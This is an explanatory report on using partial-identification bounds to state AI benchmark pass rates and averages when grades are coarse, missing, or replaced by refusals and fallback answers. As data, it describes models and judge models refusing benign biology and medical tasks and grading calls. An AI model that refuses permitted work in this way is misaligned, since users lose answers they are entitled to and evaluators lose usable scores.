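# Sharp bounds on AI capability and safety rates when grades are coarse or missing

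## What partial identification is, and why evaluation scores need it

Partial identification is a set of methods from econometrics for studying a quantity that the available data do not fully determine. The analyst reports the whole range of values that fit the data and whatever assumptions seem safe, instead of a single number. The economist Charles Manski began developing the approach systematically in the late 1980s, prompted by a survey in which researchers had lost track of many respondents. Evaluations of AI models have a similar problem. Some answers never get a grade and others get grades too coarse to show how good they were, yet the published score is usually a single number.

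### How an evaluation produces a rate

Inspect, an evaluation framework published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a fairly typical pipeline. A dataset supplies the tasks, each with a prompt and either an ideal answer or guidance for grading. A solver, which can be anything from a single model call to an agent using tools over many turns, produces an answer. A scorer then grades the answer by comparing text, asking another model or applying a custom rule. Finally, the grades are averaged. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* defines accuracy as the proportion of answers that are correct, with an option to give half marks for partly correct ones.

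That average stands in for the target quantity, which is the number the evaluator wants to know. The target quantity might be the share of all the tasks that the model would pass if every answer were properly graded. The evaluator should define it before looking at any data. Information about it is lost by the time the average is computed.

Coarse rubrics lose some information about answer quality. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models know when to decline a question, uses a language model as a judge to score each of another model's attempted answers from 1 to 5. Scores of 4 and above count as correct, so an answer that barely earns a 4 is recorded the same way as a flawless one.

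More scores are lost when refusals are discarded. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, collected 720 responses from three small open models to prompts about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. Of these, 154 were refusals, all from Llama 3.1. Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring, and doing so here would have left more than a fifth of the responses unscored.

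The grader can fail as well. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a 2026 report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a judge that declined to score two of the six safety prompts whatever the candidate had written. The "safety" average therefore covered only four prompts, and nothing in the original output flagged this. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) ran twenty-five judges on a task that asks which of two medical passages better answers a query. One judge refused 24.7% of the calls and returned unreadable output on another 22.4%, while twenty-three of the others refused none.

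What happens next depends on software conventions that few readers of a score will look up. By default, Inspect continues after a refusal and grades whatever the model produced, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. But when a grader model's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves that task out of the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four tasks: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. The reported accuracy is 0.5, from the two graded tasks. The accuracy over all four tasks could be anywhere from 0.25, if both lost grades were fails, to 0.75, if both were passes.

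### The worst-case bound

The same reasoning works for any pass/fail evaluation. Let *y* equal 1 if an answer would pass under a proper grade and 0 if it would fail. Let *z* equal 1 if the log holds a grade for it and 0 if not. (For now, suppose that the grades in the log are right.) The law of total probability splits the pass rate into a graded and an ungraded part:

P(*y* = 1) = P(*y* = 1 | *z* = 1) × P(*z* = 1) + P(*y* = 1 | *z* = 0) × P(*z* = 0)

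The evaluator can compute three of the four terms on the right. The exception is P(*y* = 1 | *z* = 0), the pass rate among the ungraded tasks. Call it *q*. Write *m* for the share of tasks with no grade, and *s* for the observed passes as a share of all tasks, graded or not. The equation becomes

P(*y* = 1) = *s* + *qm*

Since *q* is a proportion, it lies between 0 and 1, so the pass rate lies between *s* and *s* + *m*. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls bounds of this kind worst-case bounds because they require no assumptions about the missing outcomes. The width is exactly *m*, however well or badly the model did on the graded tasks. If 150 of an evaluation's 1,000 tasks are ungraded, the bounds are 15 percentage points apart.

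A bound can be correct but uninformative, as "between 0 and 1" is for any rate. The identified set contains all values of the target quantity that fit the recorded data and the stated assumptions. Bounds are sharp when they are the ends of that set. The bounds here are sharp, so narrowing them would require more data or more assumptions.

The proof takes two constructions. Take the log and fill in every blank with a fail. The result is a complete set of grades that agrees with everything in the log, and its pass rate is *s*. Now go back and fill in every blank with a pass. This set also agrees with everything in the log, and its pass rate is *s* + *m*. Someone who has only the log cannot rule out either completion, so any narrower interval would exclude a value that might be the truth. Filling in passes for a fraction *q* of the blanks gives the values in between. (In a finite run *q* moves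 in steps of one task, which is why the four-task example allows 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and nothing else.)

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, applied the bound to a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. The investigators interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and tried to find them again six months later. They located 64, of whom 21 had a home. The share of the original men with a home was therefore between 21/106 (0.20) and 63/106 (0.59). The investigators also interviewed 31 women and located 14, of whom 3 had a home, so the interval for women ran from 0.10 to 0.65. An analyst who ignored the 42 missing men would have reported 21/64, or about 33%, which looks far more precise but relies on a guess that the missing men had homes at the same rate as the men who were found.

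The same argument applies to averages as well as pass rates. Molinari proves it for the mean of any bounded function of the outcome, by placing all the missing outcomes where the function is lowest and then where it is highest. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the width of the bounds for a mean rating on a scale from 1 to *M*, which is (*M* − 1) times the missing share. If a judge scores from 1 to 5 and a tenth of its scores are missing, the bounds on the mean are 0.4 points apart. The scale must have both a minimum and a maximum. If the dollar cost of completing a task has no ceiling, for example, a single missing value leaves the average cost without an upper bound.

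Bounds can easily be correct without being sharp, even in problems this simple. In an example from Molinari, two thirds of the outcomes are observable and are spread evenly between 0 and 3. One can bound the share of all outcomes below any chosen point, and each of these bounds is sharp on its own. Yet some distributions satisfy every bound and are still impossible. One of them puts only 1/9 of all outcomes between 1 and 2, although the observed outcomes alone put 2/9 there. Econometricians call the set of distributions that satisfy all the separate bounds an outer region, meaning that it contains the identified set along with some distributions that the data rule out.

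### Why more tasks leave the width unchanged

Running more tasks reduces sampling error, which evaluators usually report with a confidence interval, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from missing grades if the same share goes missing. Suppose that observed passes make up half of all tasks and that a tenth of the tasks lose their grades. The standard error on the lower bound falls from about 2.5 percentage points with 400 tasks to about 0.25 with 40,000. The bounds on the pass rate stay at 0.50 and 0.60, because the larger run also loses a tenth of its grades.

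Econometricians have separated these two kinds of uncertainty since Tjalling Koopmans formalised the distinction in 1949. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes identification as the study of problems of inference that remain even when the sample grows without limit, and considers them the dominant difficulty in much empirical work. This seems likely to be true of large automated evaluations. Running many tasks is easy, so sampling error can be tiny, but a judge that fails to grade a tenth of the answers will still fail on a tenth of them as more tasks are added. The Manacá judge refused the same two prompts for every model, so testing more models would not have produced a score for either prompt.

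So collecting more data in the same way does not narrow the range, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) stress in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* about surveys with poor response rates. Narrowing it takes either a different type of data or an assumption. In an evaluation, a person could provide the different type of data simply by reading the answers whose verdicts came back garbled.

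### What dropping the ungraded tasks assumes

Most evaluations rely on the assumption, often implicitly. Dropping the ungraded tasks means reporting *s*/(1 − *m*), the pass rate among the graded ones. This sets *q* equal to *s*/(1 − *m*) in the equation above, which assumes that the ungraded answers would have passed at the same rate as the graded ones.

Whether that is reasonable depends on why the grades are missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases. Grades are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one has nothing to do with the task or the answer, as when a server crashes at arbitrary moments. They are missing at random if the chance may vary with things the evaluator has recorded, such as the topic, but is unrelated to the would-be grade among tasks that are alike in those respects. They are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the grade the answer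 would have had. A judge that fails to parse long, muddled answers, which also tend to be wrong, would produce grades of this last kind. (The names are treacherous, and economists sometimes write "missing at random" for plain independence between missingness and outcomes.)

Dropping ungraded tasks is safe when grades are missing completely at random, but it can mislead when they are only missing at random. Suppose a log contains 500 coding tasks, all graded, with 400 passes, and 500 chemistry tasks, of which 250 are graded, with 100 passes. Dropping the ungraded tasks gives a pass rate of 500/750, or 67%. If the missing chemistry grades resemble the recorded ones, the correct rate is 60%, the average of 80% on coding and 40% on chemistry. With no assumption about the missing grades, the same data are consistent with any pass rate from 50% to 75%.

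An evaluator can sometimes show that grades are not missing completely at random. Kashif and colleagues did this for refusals. On prompts asking how the model would feel about a social situation, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 times when the person was American. On prompts asking what action to take, the counts were 58 and 33. But nobody can show from the log alone that grades are not missing at random. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, classes missing at random as a non-refutable assumption, because it concerns the absent outcomes and no pattern in the recorded ones can contradict it. Bellibatlu and colleagues write that their judges' missing verdicts are "not missing at random". That is a sensible reading of refusals that all fell on a medical corpus, but they cannot prove it in the strict sense from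 their logs. They publish worst-case bounds next to the score on answered items, and note that the bounds are wide where refusals are common.

Manski (2026) goes further and argues that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Evaluations come close to such an experiment in one case, when a laboratory sends a random sample of its transcripts, say a tenth, to human graders. The grades for the rest are then missing completely at random by design, provided the graders return a grade for everything they receive. Grades lost to refusals or garbled verdicts are not missing by random design.

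The choice can change which system wins. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) compares versions of an agent that answers questions about medicines, using 3,772 items. The judges' verdicts were unreadable on 47–50% of items for the agent's "graph" mode, which writes prose with many claims, and on 30–35% for its "linear" mode. Graph mode comes out best if unreadable verdicts are dropped, which the paper calls standard practice, but linear mode comes out best if they are all counted as "No". Counting them as "No" sets *q* to 0 and reports the bottom of the bound, so it is no more neutral than dropping them. Both rules are ways of completing the same log, so the log is not enough to determine which mode is better.

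### Where the method came from

Researchers had been deriving bounds like these for decades in scattered work. Manski's 2026 account goes back to Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 bounded the slope of a regression line when measurement error affects the explanatory variable. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a conservative treatment of survey nonresponse that allowed for the worst possible values of the missing answers. Cochran later backed away from it because he thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful, which is still the most common complaint about the method.

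Manski (1989), the journal version of *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, gave a general form of the bound for missing outcomes. The 1988 working paper suggests that earlier work on selection may have missed this simple bound because econometricians focused on single-valued answers, and conventional wisdom held that bounds were hard to estimate and seldom informative. Many econometricians also studied the logarithm of wages, which has no obvious upper limit, so a bound on its average would have been useless. Grades on a fixed scale have a known minimum and maximum, so their average can be usefully bounded.

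In 1990 Manski extended the argument to treatment effects, where the missing outcome is the one a patient would have had under the treatment they did not receive. His 2003 book collected the theory and stated his Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. The name "partial identification" came into common use around the same time. Molinari's 2020 handbook chapter surveys thirty years of this work, from missing and interval data to models of auctions and networks. It treats the identified set as the natural first thing to report, followed by each added assumption and how much it narrows the set.

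Researchers have only recently applied partial identification to language-model graders. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) studies panels of judges with no answer key. The traditional way to estimate the judges' error rates assumes that the judges err independently of one another once the true answer is fixed. The paper finds that without this assumption, the judges' labels give only a range for those rates, and narrowing it requires outside evidence on how accurate the judges are.

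## Deciding what a refusal or a missing grade counts as

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 tasks, and the quality of each answer lies on a scale from 0 to 1. The grader is coarse and reports only which quarter of the scale an answer falls in. Each quarter is a bin, a range of the scale that receives a single grade. From lowest to highest, the bins hold 170, 170, 255 and 255 answers. The model refuses another 100 tasks, and the grades for the last 50 are unreadable.

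An answer passes if its quality is above 0.5. That threshold is the boundary between two bins, so a coarse grade is enough to determine whether an answer passed. The log contains 510 passes and 340 failures. The 50 unreadable verdicts are missing grades whatever the target quantity, but whether the 100 refusals are also missing depends on that quantity.

### Three pass rates from one log

A company deciding whether to buy access to the model mostly cares how often it will get a usable answer, which this report calls delivered performance. For this measure, each refusal is an observed failure because the model did not do the task. Only the 50 unreadable verdicts are missing.

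A government body might instead ask what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. The relevant grade for this underlying capability is the one the model would have earned by attempting the task. A refusal leaves that grade unobserved, so 150 grades are now missing.

An evaluator can also leave out the refused tasks and measure how often the model passes the other 900. This rate is useful to someone who can send refused tasks elsewhere and wants to know how far to trust the answers the model does give.

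| Target quantity | What a refusal is | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered performance | An observed failure | 510/1,000 = 0.51 | 560/1,000 = 0.56 |
| Underlying capability | A missing grade | 510/1,000 = 0.51 | 660/1,000 = 0.66 |
| Pass rate among tasks not refused | Outside the count | 510/900 ≈ 0.567 | 560/900 ≈ 0.622 |

The range for delivered performance does not overlap with the range for performance on the tasks not refused, so two evaluators could each publish a different one from the same log and both be right.

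It is better to choose the target quantity before looking at the data, since an evaluator who has seen the results may be tempted to choose the one with the best number. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI on testing claims about AI recommends first deciding whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence, then stating the claim, and then looking for evidence. Delivered performance is easier to measure directly than underlying capability, because part of underlying capability concerns answers the model never gave.

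The pass rate among tasks not refused is also flawed, because the model's safeguards affect which tasks it covers. In September 2026 the biology software company LatchBio ran Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model with strict biology safeguards, through its benchmarks. On one of them, TxBench-PP, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks on pathogen biology but never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. A pass rate on the 7 answered tasks would be a poor guide to the other 93, and comparing it with the score of a model that had attempted all 100 would be unfair. LatchBio therefore described where the model's reasoning had improved, and said that a quantitative comparison with Anthropic's Opus 5 was quite difficult.

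Runs that never finish raise the same choice. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested how the date in a model's hidden instructions affects its scores, and counted any response without a final answer as wrong. For one small open model, gpt-oss-20B, a date picked for its bad effects cut accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval by 15.6 points, from a baseline of 61.5%. Most of the drop came from a rise in responses that looped without finishing, from 29% to 46%. Users would have received fewer correct answers, so the drop in delivered performance is real. But if we treat the unfinished responses as missing, the bounds on capability are roughly 0.61 to 0.91 before the change of date and 0.46 to 0.92 after it. The second range contains the first, so we can't conclude from these scores that the model became worse at the tasks it could finish.

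### When a refusal is the safe outcome

For safety rates, a refusal is a good outcome instead of a failure. Suppose the 1,000 tasks had been harmful requests, the scale measured how much real help each answer gave, and any score above 0.5 counted as harmful. The harmful-output rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. A refusal gives no help, so it is an observed safe outcome, and only the 50 unreadable verdicts are missing. The rate is between 0.51 and 0.56, the same as for delivered performance, but here it would be a very bad result because more than half the requests got harmful answers.

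A model that refused every prompt would have a harmful-output rate of zero but would be useless. Developers therefore also measure over-refusal, which Anthropic defines as refusing to respond to benign prompts. For this rate, evaluators count the refusals themselves and don't need to grade their quality.

A refusal does not establish that a system's output was harmless in at least two cases. First, an agent may refuse after it has started working. On LatchBio's benchmarks outside biosecurity, most refusals came after Fable 5.1 had started its analysis, and the median run of this kind had already produced about 1,900 tokens of output and run four commands. If the request had been harmful, some of the harm might have been in those tokens, so a grader would need to read everything before the refusal too. Second, a system may pass blocked requests to another model. The user then gets an answer,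 and whether it is harmful depends on what the second model wrote.

How to count a refusal also depends on whether a safety evaluation measures behaviour or dangerous capability. A refusal is almost no evidence about whether a model could help make a weapon once an attacker has bypassed its safeguards. Counting refusals as failed attempts would understate that danger, and stronger safeguards would make the understatement larger, even though the attacker is assumed to have defeated them.

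### Claude Fable 5 and its substitute answers

These distinctions mattered in practice in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened requests for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It accepted the many false positives it expected so that it could release the model for other work.

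*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's own apps passed blocked requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose answer is called a fallback. The programming interface that most evaluators use instead returned a refusal by default, and evaluators could either turn on the fallback or score the task as a failure.

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) turned the fallback on. Fable 5 came top of its Intelligence Index with 64.9, and Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks as the fallback. That share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions on which the blended score was 53%, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of office-style work, as Artificial Analysis reported separately. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of user sessions. So the effect of the safeguards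 on a score depends heavily on how much science the benchmark contains.

Vals AI, another independent tester, saw frequent refusals on questions about biology and cybersecurity and also ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the model 75.15% on its overall index and 93.18% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall index fell only to 74.92%, but the GPQA score fell to 55.56%. According to The Batch's article, the model's rank fell from second to ninety-fourth.

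Both GPQA scores are correct and complete measures of delivered performance, but for different users. Someone using an Anthropic app would have received a correct answer about 93% of the time, though often from Opus 4.8. Someone using the programming interface without a fallback would have received one about 56% of the time. Neither score shows Fable 5's own capability on the blocked questions. Outsiders could not look that up elsewhere, because Anthropic had not publicly released Mythos 5, the version of the model without these safeguards.

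Delivered performance also goes out of date when the safeguards change. In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, and by then Opus 5 was answering blocked requests. Either change could alter a blended science score even if Fable 5 stayed the same. A delivered score should therefore be reported with its date and the name of the fallback model.

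### What a blended score reveals about capability

Suppose a tester publishes only a blended pass rate *S* and the share *f* of tasks on which a fallback answered. Split *S* into two parts:

*S* = *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the share of all tasks that the first model answered itself and passed, and *b* is the share that the fallback model answered and passed. The first model's capability *C* is

*C* = *a* + *c*

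where *c* is the share of all tasks that the fallback answered but the first model would have passed if it had been allowed to try. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

*C* = *S* − *b* + *c*

Neither *b* nor *c* can be below 0 or above *f*. Capability is lowest when the fallback passed every task it took over and the first model would have failed them all, which gives *S* − *f*. It is highest when the fallback failed them all and the first model would have passed them all, which gives *S* + *f*. Since capability is a proportion, the bounds stop at 0 and 1:

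max(0, *S* − *f*) ≤ *C* ≤ min(1, *S* + *f*)

These bounds are sharp. If *S* is smaller than *f*, the fallback could have supplied every pass, and the first model could have a capability of 0. The first model answered only 1 − *f* of the tasks, so if *S* + *f* is greater than 1, the fallback must have passed at least *S* + *f* − 1 of all tasks. Subtracting that minimum from *S* and adding *f* gives 1.

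For Humanity's Last Exam, *S* is 0.53 and *f* is 0.09, so Fable 5's capability is between 0.44 and 0.62. Opus 4.8 scored a little over 7 points less than the blended result, or about 45–46%. The lower bound is just below that, so the published figures alone do not prove that Fable 5 was better than Opus 4.8 on the whole exam. It would be surprising if it weren't, because the lower bound requires Opus 4.8 to succeed on every blocked question and Fable 5 to fail on all of them, but ruling that out takes an assumption about the two models.

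The formula needs a pass rate and a share of tasks, but published figures often measure other things. We can't apply it to the Intelligence Index score of 64.9 and the 8% fallback share, because the index is a weighted composite. In the version that Artificial Analysis described a week after the launch, a fifth of the weight was on GDPval-AA, whose results are Elo ratings (relative scores from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess). For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallbacks had served about 4% of output tokens. We can't use that figure as *f* either, because *f* is a share of tasks, and a short blocked answer and a long coding session each count as one task.

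A refusal rate can be ambiguous even when it is reported as a share of tasks. The Batch's article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents on long jobs. It gives pass rates of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If these are plain averages over tasks, only about 15% of tasks were diverted. With *S* at 0.22, capability is between 0.07 and 0.37 if the share is 0.15, and between 0 and 0.57 if it is 0.35.

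The range *S* ± *f* is 2*f* wide because the reader does not know how many of the passes came from the fallback. A tester can halve this width by also publishing *a*, the score with every fallback counted as a failure. Capability then lies between *a* and *a* + *f*, which is the ordinary worst-case bound.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports all three numbers for two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work at a computer's command line, fallbacks assisted on 23 of 267 tasks. The blended score was 85.02%, and counting the assisted tasks as failures lowered it to 79.03%. The blended score and the share of assisted tasks alone would put capability between 76.4% and 93.6%. Adding the stricter score narrows the range to 79.0% to 87.6%.

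The bounds are much wider on SRE Bench. Fallbacks assisted on 195 of its 262 tasks, the blended score was 22.90%, and the stricter score was 10.69%. Fable 5.1's own capability could be anywhere from 0.107 to 0.851. Vals AI prints an error margin of 2.6 percentage points beside the blended score, but its *Methodology* explains that these margins are standard errors, which describe sampling error. A reader who took the margin as the uncertainty about Fable 5.1's own capability would understate that uncertainty by a factor of more than ten.

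Two scores can bound a model's accuracy even when the share of questions it answered is not reported. On GPQA in June, the blended score was 37.6 points higher than the strict score. If both scores describe the same set of answers, the difference is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 got right in Fable 5's place. Fable 5 then answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself and got 55.6% of all questions right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89%. The bounds on its capability over the full set are 0.556 and 1, because the two scores are consistent with all the wrong answers coming from Opus 4.8.

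### When the judge is what fails

A model's refusal sometimes counts as an outcome and sometimes as missing data. When a judge fails to grade an answer, that grade counts as missing data for every pass rate and harmful-output rate considered so far, because the answer has some quality even though it wasn't recorded.

The size of the gap can depend on which judge the evaluator chose. In *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the medical relevance calls. After also removing its unreadable outputs, Bellibatlu and colleagues had 583 verdicts from 1,000 calls. On identical prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. If an evaluator relied on Sonnet for pass/fail grades and lost them at this rate, the bounds would be about 42 percentage points wide, and switching to Haiku would remove most of that width.

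*JudgeSense* measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when someone rewords the instructions, and its treatment of unreadable outputs and refusals follows from that goal. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable output as disagreement because the judge did complete a response. They exclude pairs with a refusal because the judge never reached a verdict to compare. Counting a refusal as a verdict would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would score as perfectly consistent.

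Leaving refusals out is a problem here, as the paper acknowledges, because rewording a prompt can change whether the judge answers at all. The refusals are therefore partly a result of the rewording under study. Bellibatlu and colleagues recomputed the scores on the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude judges had answered under both wordings, and the scores barely changed. That is reassuring about comparisons between the judges on those items, but it doesn't address the items that Sonnet refused. The worst-case bounds on Sonnet's consistency run from 0.486 to 0.746.

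Smaller gaps can also matter, depending on which scores are missing. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tested five judges on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Each judge was supposed to score 1,200 responses on seven metrics, for a total of 8,400 scores per judge. The two commercial judges returned every score. Of the three that ran locally, Gemma-4-31B-it failed to return 137 scores, Qwen3.8-27B 54 and Granite-4.2-30B 7. Rerunning the missing items produced the same gaps.

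Gemma's 137 missing scores are 1.6% of its total, but 57 of them were on correctness and 50 on completeness. Correctness scores were therefore missing for 4.75% of responses, which puts the bounds on Gemma's average correctness score 0.0475 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is wider than the largest difference in correctness that any judge found between the two coaching models in the main comparison, which was 0.036. The missing scores were spread across 125 responses, or 10.4%, so the bounds on the share of responses that were satisfactory on all seven metrics could be up to 10.4 percentage points apart.

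Some evidence links the missing scores to quality. DeShong and colleagues state that the scores are not missing at random, since the gaps cluster in particular judges and metrics and, for Gemma, in longer prompts. Gemma also failed to score correctness for 3 of the 35 responses that hit the length limit, most of which trailed off into repeated or invented text. That is nearly twice its overall failure rate on correctness, although three cases are very little evidence.

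### Excluding, scoring as wrong and imputing

The three main conventions for turning an incomplete log into a single score are to exclude the ungraded tasks, score them as wrong, or impute them, which means filling in an estimated grade. On the 1,000-task log, excluding the 150 ungraded tasks gives 510/850, or 0.60, and scoring them as wrong gives 510/1,000, or 0.51. Imputing the pass rate of the graded tasks to the ungraded ones also gives 0.60 because, like exclusion, it assumes that both groups have the same pass rate.

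Whether a convention is harmless depends on the target quantity. For underlying capability, 0.60 and 0.51 are both possible. The first is correct if 90 of the 150 ungraded answers would have passed, and the second if none would have. For delivered performance, the log is enough to show that excluding refusals is an error, because the resulting 0.60 is above the upper bound of 0.56. Scoring every ungraded answer as wrong gives 0.51, which is too low for the pass rate among tasks not refused, where the lower bound is about 0.567.

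Scoring refusals as wrong is correct for delivered performance without a fallback. It is also often a software default, and a reader may not be able to tell that it was applied. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refusal in Inspect typically scores zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". Inspect also drops unreadable verdicts from a judge, so its defaults would usually give 510/950, or about 0.537, in the example. This is a possible value of delivered performance, but it mixes two conventions, counting refusals as wrong and excluding unreadable verdicts, and a reader could not tell that from the number alone.

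Scoring a missing grade as wrong gives the lowest possible capability score, so people sometimes defend it as conservative. In a safety test, the same rule can be lenient. If the software turns an unreadable verdict into a zero and a zero means "no harm", the evaluator reports the bottom of the range for the harmful-output rate, 0.51 in the example above, when the true rate could be 0.56. A cautious evaluator would score unreadable verdicts as ones.

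DeShong and colleagues excluded any response that one or more of their five judges had not scored. This left between 378 and 400 of the 400 responses in the main comparison, depending on the metric. They did not impute missing scores, and they state that the results describe the responses every judge was able to score. That is a legitimate target quantity, though narrower than what most benchmark readers will have in mind.

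If the blended score is read as a measure of the first model, a fallback is a kind of imputation, because the second model's grade replaces the one the first model never received. This is better than copying an average from other tasks, since the grades come from real answers to the right questions, but those answers are another model's. If the fallback is weaker on the blocked subject, which is usually why it was chosen, the imputed grades will probably be too low.

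Evaluators can let readers choose among these conventions by publishing the counts behind the score. For a pass/fail test, these are the first model's own passes and failures, its refusals, the fallback model's passes and failures, and the judge's missing verdicts. Collecting them can take little work. UK AISI's Inspect has a setting that raises an error whenever a model refuses, and its logs record which model produced each answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required more work in June 2026. It recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search for those events to find out which model they had tested.

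## Bounding averages and pass rates from coarse grades

An evaluator can work out a pass rate knowing only which side of the pass mark each answer fell on, but average quality also depends on where answers fall within each bin. An answer in the third quarter of the scale might have a quality of 0.51 or 0.74, and the log doesn't record which. Evaluators usually give every answer in a bin the same number, such as the bin's midpoint. In the 1,000-task example, this gives an average of 0.55 over the 850 graded answers. Using that figure for all 1,000 tasks means guessing that the answers in each bin average out to its midpoint and that the 150 missing answers were as good as the rest.

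### Replacing each grade with its range

We can bound the average without guessing where each recorded grade falls within its bin or what the missing grades would have been. Setting each recorded grade to the bottom of its bin and each missing grade to the bottom of the whole scale, then averaging, gives the lower bound. Using the tops instead gives the upper bound.

| Grade | Answers | Bottom | Top | Sum of bottoms | Sum of tops |
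|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 170 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 42.5 |
| Second quarter | 170 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 42.5 | 85 |
| Third quarter | 255 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 127.5 | 191.25 |
| Top quarter | 255 | 0.75 | 1 | 191.25 | 255 |
| Missing | 150 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 361.25 | 723.75 |

Dividing the totals by 1,000 gives a lower bound of 0.361 and an upper bound of 0.724 on mean quality. These bounds treat refusals as missing, so they apply to underlying capability. For delivered performance, a refusal has a known quality of 0, and the upper bound drops to 0.624.

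These bounds are sharp. The log would be the same if every answer were at the bottom of its range or if every answer were at the top, and moving the answers gradually from bottom to top gives every average in between. (Strictly, the average can get arbitrarily close to the lower bound but can't reach it, because an answer of exactly 0.5 fails and belongs to the second bin.) Molinari treats such problems as interval data, with a missing outcome as the special case in which the interval is the whole scale. The method works because raising any answer's quality always raises the average, though it doesn't always raise a variance or a measure of concentration.

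The width of the bounds is the average width of the ranges. Here 85% of the answers have a range 0.25 wide and 15% have a range 1 wide, so the bounds are 0.2125 + 0.15 = 0.3625 wide. More than half of that width comes from answers that the judge did grade. Grading the 150 missing answers on the same rubric would reduce the width only to 0.25, because every answer would then have a range 0.25 wide.

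Many benchmarks weight some tasks more heavily than others. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) proves the weighted version of the bound for financial data with some values unobserved. In this version, ungraded tasks add their share of the total weight to the width. If the 150 ungraded tasks carried 30% of the weight, they would add 0.30 to the width instead of 0.15.

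An evaluator who reports both an average and a pass rate should treat missing grades the same way in both. *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of long analyses in single-cell biology, counted one missing judge record as a fail in its pass rate but left it out of its average rubric scores. This hardly matters for one record among 1,068 runs. But in the 1,000-task example, the same practice would give a pass rate of 0.51, which is the lowest possible value, and a midpoint average of 0.55, which assumes the missing answers were typical.

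### Where to put the edges of a rubric

The pass mark of 0.5 is a boundary between bins, so the bounds on the pass rate, 0.51 and 0.66, differ only because some grades are missing. Suppose a customer instead wants to know what share of answers scored above 0.6, which falls inside the third bin. The 255 answers in the top bin did, and anywhere from none to all of the 255 in the third bin and the 150 with missing grades may have. The share is therefore between 0.255 and 0.66, and the width of the bounds grows from 0.15 to 0.405.

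Any other mark strictly inside the third bin, such as 0.51 or 0.74, gives the same bounds, because the log doesn't show where scores fall within that bin.

The choice of cutoff can greatly change the pass rate. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, passes a task if its overall score is at least 85% and no component of the rubric scores below 3. Under this rule, 31.72% of runs pass. Lowering the overall cutoff to 75% would pass 53.86%, and raising it to 95% would pass 7.38%. If the benchmark had recorded only whether each score was below 75%, between 75% and 95%, or higher, a reader could conclude only that the pass rate at 85% was between 7% and 54%. The ranking of the agents changed much less. Its correlation with the ranking at 85% was at least 0.94 for cutoffs from 75% to 90%, and 0.87 at 95%.

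So an evaluator should first decide on the pass marks, including any that different audiences care about, and then put a rubric edge at each one. A pass/fail grade is enough if only one pass rate will ever be needed, but it bounds an average loosely. With a single edge at 0.5, mean quality in the example could be anywhere from 0.255 to 0.83.

Extra bin edges narrow the bounds on an average most when they are placed where most of the answers are. Splitting each of the top two bins in half would cut the part of the width due to coarseness from 0.2125 to about 0.149. Splitting the bottom two instead would cut it only to 0.17, because fewer answers fall there.

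Bounds computed for different marks cannot always hold at the same time. The pass rate at 0.5 could be as low as 0.51, and the pass rate at 0.75 could be as high as 0.405, but not for the same answers, because that would leave only 10.5% of them in the third bin, which contains 25.5% of the answers in the log. Molinari gives the full condition for a distribution to fit the log, which is that every range on the scale must hold at least the share of answers whose bins lie entirely inside it.

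### Averages from published quantiles

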